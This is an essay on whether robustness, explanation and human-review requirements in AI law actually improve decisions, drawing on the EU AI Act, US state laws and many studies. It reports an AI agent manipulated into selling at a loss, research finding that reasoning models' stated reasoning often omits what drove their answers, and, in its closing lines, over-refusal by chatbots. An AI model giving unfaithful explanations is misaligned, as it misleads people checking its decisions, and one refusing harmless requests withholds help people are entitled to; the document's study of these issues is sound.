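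A robustness requirement can still lower measured accuracy. For example, a model might learn to recognise pneumonia partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on the X-rays of its sickest patients. Training the model to ignore the mark would lower its score on test images from that hospital, but would probably help patients everywhere else. In such a case, the drop in test accuracy is not evidence that the requirement made outcomes worse.

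Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a provider has to specify both which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. They note that protection against attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. In a worked example from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), the developers of a track detector for an autonomous system may argue that resistance to attacks is irrelevant to its use, provided that a team with expertise in safety, AI and the relevant field approves the argument.

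This flexibility helps only if providers use it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy and robustness to focus on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. Under Article 15, the European Commission must also encourage benchmarks, which *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests could become de facto industry standards. If the popular benchmark resembled the CIFAR-10 attack test, a provider might give up accuracy to score well on it even though nobody attacks its product. Tamponi and colleagues favour specialised standards for each field instead, which would make that mistake less likely but take much longer to write.

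### Language models and agents

The figures for image classifiers shouldn't be applied to chatbots, let alone to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In these tests, an attacker can change an image's pixels only by a tiny, measurable amount, up to the limit ε. That limit has no obvious equivalent for language models, because an attacker can write anything, including a plausible story or an instruction hidden in a web page. Yang and colleagues warn that even for image systems, small pixel changes cover only a small part of the possible attacks.

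A language model trained to resist manipulation may give fewer wrong answers but refuse harmless requests more often, which a test of clean accuracy might not detect.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what weak robustness can look like in an agent. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5. The people who exploited Claude didn't need any special software.

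Accuracy is hard to define for much of this work, because a task such as allocating scarce housing assistance has no single correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore think robustness is the most useful of Article 15's measures for agents. But they find that the act treats robustness narrowly, as resistance to technical faults. A provider can achieve that with backups and fail-safes, but a backup wouldn't have stopped Claude from giving discounts.

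The break-even calculation still applies to agents. A shopkeeper who forbids her agent to offer discounts protects herself from tricksters but may lose honest customers, and the best rule depends on how many of each she has and how much a trickster can take. One successful attack can do much more damage through an agent with access to a bank account than through a classifier that labels photos, which is a reason to accept a larger loss of usefulness in exchange for robustness.

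### Conflicts with privacy and fairness

Robustness can also damage properties other than accuracy. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) looked at every pairing of five properties that people want from AI, including fairness, privacy and robustness, and found examples in which improving one made the other worse.

Robust training can weaken privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on an HIV clinic's records, a correct guess that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient there. Adversarial training can give individual records more influence over the model, which makes them easier to detect. Cresswell cites a study by Song and colleagues in which all six of the tested defences against adversarial examples made membership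 inference more successful.

The usual protection against such attacks is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by a single record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here ε and δ measure how much privacy the method may lose and are unrelated to the earlier pixel changes. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding or removing your record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11, so an attacker learns very little about whether your record was included.

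Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by capping how much each record can change the model and then adding random noise. The cap reduces the influence of unusual records most. Suppose a typical patient's record would move the model by 0.5 units, and a record from a small minority group would move it by 4 because the model still predicts poorly for that group. A cap of 1 leaves the typical record's influence unchanged but cuts the minority record's by three-quarters. The model then learns less about the group for which it is already least accurate, so the accuracy gap between groups widens.

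Fairness can conflict with privacy. A company can't easily check whether its model works equally well for people of different races or ages without collecting data on race and age, which hackers could steal. The AI Act makes this check hard to avoid, since it requires providers to report accuracy for specific persons or groups as well as overall (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*).

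Robustness and fairness can also conflict. Adversarial training tends to increase the differences in accuracy between categories, so some categories may lose much more accuracy than the average. Conversely, efforts to make a model fairer to a small group can make that group's cases easier to attack.

Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and acknowledges that helpful ones exist. He gives one example for each pairing, which shows that a conflict is possible but not how often it occurs or how much damage it does. His claim that such conflicts are "pervasive" therefore goes further than his evidence.

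Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that developers can often build many models that have about the same overall accuracy but make their mistakes on different people. Previous research suggests that a developer can search among these models for one that is fairer or simpler without giving up accuracy. Meeting a fairness requirement would then take the developer some effort but wouldn't make the model worse for its users, at least until the developer had found the best of these models.

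NIST acknowledges in the AI RMF that the characteristics it recommends can conflict. It notes that accuracy can conflict with robustness, and that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which may in turn affect fairness. It doesn't expect every characteristic to matter equally in every setting. An organisation using the framework has to weigh them in context and resolve conflicts transparently and justifiably. A hospital could therefore follow the framework and still choose a less robust model that misses fewer cancers.

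That freedom is easy to lose when someone else turns the framework into a questionnaire. An insurer that asks separately about robustness, privacy and fairness gives a company credit for each technique it adds, and may never learn that a privacy technique made the model less accurate for a minority group. Cresswell recommends that developers decide which properties matter most before they build a system, and retest all of them whenever they change the system to improve one.

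## Does requiring explanations lead to better decisions?

Making a model explainable can also reduce its accuracy, depending on how the developer does it. The developer can use a model simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules, but it may make more mistakes than a complex model. Or the developer can keep the complex model and attach an explanation to each output. This doesn't change the model's accuracy, but the explanation may be false, and it can change what people do with the output.

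### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US credit law specifies which approach companies should take. *Article 13* of the AI Act (European Commission edition) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and "use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticize the act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, which makes it hard to know what would satisfy the act.

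Other rules protect the person affected by the decision. If an employer relies on a high-risk system to turn down a job applicant, *Article 86*, in the European Commission's edition, lets her ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear when this right takes effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, most of the act became applicable in August 2026, but some duties were postponed, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, says in a commentary that the new right may have limited effect because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

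American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

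The CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that they had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify any. In a 2023 circular, it told them not to tick reasons on a sample form unless those reasons were accurate. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the official comment still requires accurate reasons.

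### Are simple models less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often perform as well as complex ones on tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful entries such as age and income. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that may draw on more than 130 factors.

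COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time, so matching it doesn't show that simple rules can match a very good model. Photographs and free text are also harder cases for simple rules, because a single pixel or word means little alone. But Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well, so companies wouldn't have to give up accuracy. A milder version would make companies that sell opaque models report how accurate a readable one would be, which would at least stop them from assuming without measurement that it would be less accurate.

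The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Plausible medical theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that medicine should prefer systems that have proved accurate in careful testing, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it means using less accurate systems.

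Rudin and London would both choose the more accurate model if the difference were large and the testing were sound. But testing may miss the mistakes that matter. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, a readable list of rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

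A neural network was more accurate on the same data, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had spotted. London could reply that the researchers tested the models on the wrong task, since predicting deaths under normal care is different from deciding who needs care. A trial of the actual decision might have exposed the problem, but only by harming patients, whereas reading the rules exposed it before anyone was hurt.

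### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin also objects to attached explanations, pointing out that if one always agreed with the complex model, nobody would need the complex model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states a similar idea as a theorem. Rao treats the model f and its explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs, and measures the complexity of each by K, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it exactly.

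Suppose that g is simpler than f but gives the same output on every input. The shortest program for g would then also reproduce f, so

K(f) ≤ K(g)

But g was supposed to be simpler, which means K(g) < K(f). These can't both be true, so a simpler explanation must differ from the model on at least one input.

That one input might never occur in practice. The theorem also compares the explanation with the model rather than with the truth, so the explanation may be right where the two disagree. The theorem therefore doesn't show that simple models are less accurate than complex ones. K depends on what a model does rather than how large it is, so a network with a billion parameters has an exact one-line explanation if the rule it has learned fits on one line.

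Rao also shows how quickly an explanation of a whole model can grow. If each input is divided into ten steps, a model with two inputs has 100 regions to describe, and a model with eight has 100 million. But a model with a simple structure needs a much shorter explanation, since a formula that adds up eight weighted inputs takes one line. Rao claims that, for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation even modestly shorter than a full table of its answers gets at least a quarter of cases wrong. The proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, and a model that predicts anything useful isn't random anyway.

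Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. Neither the AI Act nor the US credit rule requires all three. A refused borrower wants to know about her own application. Rao accepts that an explanation of one part of a model's behaviour can be accurate for that part and much simpler than an explanation of the whole.

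### What do people do with explanations?

Regulators hope that a doctor who can see why an AI reached its answer will notice when the reason is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

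Each clinician then saw six cases with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps showing the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
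|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps offset about 2.3 points of the damage from the biased model, but this effect was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a large benefit is still possible. The heatmaps could have alerted clinicians to the bias. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

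These explanations don't seem to have made anyone's decisions worse. But a hospital might treat them as a safeguard and skip the testing that would have caught the biased model.

Readable models have a similar problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but some people could also see the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment.

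In one experiment, people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some of them could see the model's two-feature formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and so priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. They were less likely to correct this mistake than people who couldn't see the formula. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the formula could more easily guess the model's predictions. But they followed its advice no more closely than people using a hidden eight-feature model, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

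The cause seems to have been too much information. In the fourth experiment, the researchers warned some participants when an apartment was unusual, which essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. People who saw the formula also did better at correcting mistakes in the experiment where everyone first made their own estimate. A rule that only requires a company to reveal how its model works could therefore make errors harder to notice, though a better display might prevent that. The participants were members of the public, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

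In many studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was much better at the task than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) gives an example in which people identified fake reviews 51.1% of the time and the AI 87.0%. Together they managed 74.6%, so it would have been best to let the AI decide alone.

For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 participants to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But showing them explanations had no significant benefit over showing only how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

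An explanation can help some people and hurt others without changing average accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it makes users 2 points more accurate when the AI is right and 8 points less accurate when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the gain and the loss are both 1.6 points, so overall accuracy doesn't change. At 90%, users gain 1 point overall, and at 70% they lose 1 point. The same explanation requirement could therefore improve decisions with a good model and worsen them with a poor one, where people most need protection.

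### When explanations help

Newer studies have mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, but it makes it hard to defend a general claim that explanations help or that they harm.

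*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes a study of radiology reports in which seeing the AI's explanations moved people towards the right answer even when they and the AI had both made incorrect predictions. A reader can sometimes see that an explanation is bad and think again, as regulators hope.

The effect of explanations may also depend on the reader. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of individual predictions increased accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking but increased it among people who do. A company can't easily design one display that suits both groups.

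Some trials are too small to show much. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for forty patients without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with an AI recommendation plus an explanation. The recommendation with an explanation brought a slight improvement that was not statistically significant.

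Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when to trust an explanation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten gave any participants feedback on whether their decisions were right. None compared people who received this feedback with people who didn't. A radiologist who uses the same tool for a year and sees the biopsy results might learn to interpret its explanations much better than these studies suggest, or might stop reading them.

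### When the stated reason isn't the real one

If a recruiter asks a language model why it ranked an applicant low, it can produce a clear explanation in seconds, but the stated reasons may have had nothing to do with the ranking. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily faithful.

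Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that consistently answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably not answering for the reasons it gives. The rate of such cases ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

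The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet look very different because Chen and colleagues counted only questions where a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs. Neither figure measures how often everyday explanations are false. Companies have since released several generations of models, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

An unfaithful explanation can do more harm than none. Suppose a hiring model marks an applicant down for a career gap she took to have a baby, but the explanation she receives is "limited technical experience". She pays for a course, applies again and is rejected again. The explanation gives her no reason to suspect discrimination, so she never brings a claim. The employer can show a regulator that it gave her a clear explanation, and may believe the explanation is true.

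A false explanation shouldn't satisfy the law. A court could decide that it isn't "meaningful" under the AI Act, and the US credit rule requires explanations to be accurate. But someone has to discover that the explanation is false, and a fluent paragraph gives readers little reason to check. Teodorescu and colleagues describe a related risk for developers called "fairwashing", in which explanation tools make a biased model appear fair.

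Explanations from language models can also persuade people who are supposed to be checking the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations written by a language model. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's overall accuracy hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result matches what Bansal and colleagues found with older kinds of explanation.

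A company can test a model's explanation instead of trusting it. If the explanation for a refused loan is a short employment history, the lender can lengthen the history in a copy of the application and run the model again. If the decision stays the same however long the history is, the explanation is at best incomplete. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly recommends judging AI support by how well people perform and recover from errors, not only by their confidence and trust.

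### Reasons for the person affected

All these experiments test whether explanations help the person making a decision. Many supporters of a right to explanation care more about the person affected by it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions if they don't know the reasons. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), adds in a business manual that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

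An applicant who is refused a loan because of unpaid debts may find that the debts belong to a stranger with the same name. The lender's model works as intended on the data it has, and only the applicant knows that the data are wrong. An experiment that stops once a participant decides can't count a mistake that the applicant would have corrected on appeal.

Many people also think that anyone who makes an important decision about a person owes that person a reason, even if the reason changes nothing. Accuracy studies cannot support or refute this view, because they measure how often decisions are right and the view is about how people should be treated.

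Reasons sent to an applicant after a decision can't make the decision-maker trust the AI too much. A legislature could therefore require them without also requiring explanations on the decision-maker's screen, where most of the experiments found problems. Article 86 and the US credit rule already work this way. The main drawback is that a lender may have to use a simpler model to be sure the reasons it gives are true. Credit applications are mostly tabular data, where Rudin expects simple models to do about as well as complex ones, so the lender may lose little accuracy. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could lose much more.

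## Does requiring human review make AI decisions safer?

An applicant who spots a mistake in the reasons she receives needs someone who can change the decision. Many AI rules therefore require a person to oversee the system or to review decisions it influenced. The requirement protects people only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### What the rules ask of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The article tells providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A separate article makes deployers choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act doesn't generally require a person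 to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (Some police and border uses can escape that rule.)

Colorado's SB 26-189 instead gives people a right to ask for a review after a decision goes against them, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision, considers the primary evidence and doesn't default to the system's output. In its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) added that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. The draft also barred AI from assisting in the review. According to Staney (2026) in the recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the attorney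 general adopted a later version on 19 November that keeps the ban on AI assistance and gives employers 45 days to finish a review. The adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and xAI's lawsuit has put enforcement on hold.

California has gone further for people who already have a job. Governor Newsom vetoed one version of its "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2025 but signed a new one, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that if employers rely primarily on such a system, a human must "corroborate" its output. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) expects reviewers to go through evaluations, personnel files, work product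 and witness interviews. If they can't corroborate the output, the employer can't use it.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, create a different incentive. They cover a tool only if a business uses it without "human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan describes this involvement as requiring a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the duties to notify people and offer them an appeal by having someone review the tool's output. That may be a fair exchange if the reviewer does the job properly, but if she only appears to, the people affected get neither a real review nor an appeal.

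### Agreeing too easily

A reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring human review in very little time. In 2023 ProPublica reported that software at the US health insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the diagnosis and treatment didn't match, and that Cigna's doctors then rejected more than 300,000 of these claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care.

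Reviewers can defer to an AI even when they have more time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The researchers planted more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, so these figures don't measure how often patients would be harmed. But the results show that after seeing a wrong suggestion, an expert may miss an answer they could have found alone.

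Colorado's adopted rules try to deal with this by presuming, as Staney describes them, that an AI score influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it. To rebut that presumption, the employer needs evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed other substantial information and had enough time, authority and expertise. Staney points out that many companies bought these tools so that recruiters could get through candidates faster.

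Requiring review of too many decisions can also leave less time for each one. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) told Colorado that notices about minor decisions, each carrying a right to human review, would leave staff less time to help people who had suffered serious harm. Its members would save money under a narrower rule, but the concern is reasonable. EPIC, a privacy group, complained in October that companies could use the draft rules to avoid responsibility. Both could be right, since a rule can cover too many decisions and still be too easy to satisfy in each one.

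### Overruling the system when it is right

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of overriding recommendations they should have accepted. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have.

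Whether a reviewer helps depends on how accurate the system already is. For example, a hypothetical reviewer might catch 60% of the system's errors and wrongly reverse 4% of its correct decisions.

| System's errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |

If c is the share of errors she catches and w is the share of correct decisions she wrongly reverses, her review breaks even when

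system's error rate = w / (c + w)

Here the break-even error rate is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%. If the system makes fewer errors than that, the reviewer makes its decisions worse overall. A review requirement that helped people when a company bought its first model could therefore start to hurt them after a few upgrades, even though the reviewer is just as careful as before.

Review on request can avoid much of this problem. Suppose people appeal 100 of the third system's decisions, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors, because applicants often know when a company has their facts wrong. If the same reviewer sees only those 100 decisions, she corrects 18 errors and adds about three, so the total falls from 50 to about 35. This is a better result than she gets by reviewing everything, with a tenth of the work. But it helps only those who appeal, and a frightened tenant or an applicant who never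 learns about the tool may not do so.

Rules can also affect how often reviewers overrule the system. Under Colorado's adopted rules, an employer can cite a decision "not consistent with" the AI's output as evidence that its review was meaningful. The August draft similarly counted a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. A careful reviewer who agrees with a correct decision produces no such evidence, so an employer with a very accurate tool has some reason to keep a few disagreements on record, though it can also use records of the reviewer's independent work.

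Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the October draft's presumption of influence would weaken the incentive to conduct human review at all.

Banning AI from the review is also risky. It stops a company from using one model to approve another's mistake, but it means a reviewer can't use AI to find the one page in a long file that would win the appeal.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

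*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies also give agencies an excuse to use flawed algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject, because human review supposedly makes them safe. If an agency adopts an algorithm for this reason, the review requirement should be compared with not using the algorithm at all. Green shows that agencies can use this excuse but doesn't measure how many have.

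He proposes instead that the agency justify the arrangement before anyone uses it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review and approve the case. This would take longer than naming a reviewer, and an agency might keep using unaided officials who make more mistakes than the algorithm would.

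In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to a highly automated system, such as a reviewer, may take the blame for what happened despite having had little control over it. That person then shields the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. People are predictably bad at watching a machine that usually works because they become complacent, and the investigators also blamed Uber for doing too little about this and for overseeing its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

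When a reviewer takes the blame, the company that could redesign the system has less reason to do so. California's AB 2575, which the legislature passed in 2026, tries to prevent this in medicine. According to Tobey and colleagues, the bill would protect clinicians' choice about whether to override an AI tool and stop the tool's developers and deployers from using that choice as a defence in court. This would give hospitals more reason to care whether the tool works well.

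### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest test of the idea, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without AI.

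The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combinations did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than on decisions, but creation tasks made up only about a tenth of the results, and their average gain over the better partner could have been due to chance.

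The laws above concern decisions, so the average loss is evidence against requiring human review when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, but not when the reviewer is more accurate. A company has to measure the accuracy of both to find out which case applies. If a law requires review but not this measurement, people have to guess which is more accurate.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) examined why experts gain so little from AI assistance. They gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's medical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was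 unsure.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both judgments relied on the same image and the same shadow could make both wrong. They also took longer when they used the AI. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these habits can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone. In related work on 140 radiologists, neither experience nor earlier use of AI reliably predicted who would benefit, which makes it hard for a hospital to choose the competent overseers that the AI Act requires.

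These systems are old. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and Agarwal and colleagues' AI came from a research project that began before that. Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors diagnosing written cases did about as well with GPT-4 as without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. In their 2025 trial of 92 doctors deciding how to treat patients, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

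Training doesn't seem to stop people from deferring to AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT's advice on six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received correct advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies done without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not be the cause. If it is, relying on the tool gradually makes doctors worse at checking it.

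### Fewer readings and more cancers found

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. In *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is common in Europe. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the great majority and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

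With AI support, screening caught 80.5% of the cancers found before the next round, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms were no more common. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% fewer readings.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (338 versus 262). Better screening should also prevent cancers from appearing between screenings, but the AI group still had 82 of these, compared with 93 in the other group. That 12% lower rate could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure deaths, and while some of the extra cancers may have been caught years earlier than they otherwise would have been, others may have grown too slowly ever to hurt anyone.

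Even so, a law requiring two radiologists to read every scan would have kept the arrangement that found fewer cancers and took more work. The Swedish clinics used the AI to decide which scans a second radiologist should read. Few experiments divide the work in advance like this; only three of those that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled did so. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every scan and no group relied on AI alone, so the results don't support removing people altogether. Article 14 leaves room for the Swedish design because it requires oversight in proportion to the risk.

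### Loosening review in Utah

The amount of human review can also change over time. *Utah Approves 1st AI Pilot to Issue Initial Prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot begun in October 2026 that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians check the decisions after the AI has made them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

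This puts the most human effort where Utah knows least about the system, and it avoids permanently requiring physicians to approve every prescription, which they might soon do without looking. But a few hundred patients are too few to rule out rare errors. As a rule of thumb, if n cases produce no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That is 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500, assuming that the physicians notice every mistake. Such rates may be acceptable for acne cream. For a drug that could kill someone, 0.6% could mean six deaths in every thousand patients, and a state would need far more cases before it let physicians stop approving each prescription.

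## Do cautious AI systems withhold help that people need?

Someone who can't wait for a physician may ask a chatbot instead, and the chatbot may decline to answer. Declining is sometimes right, but researchers call it over-refusal when the request was harmless or the system should have helped for some other reason.

### Why refusals rarely lead to blame

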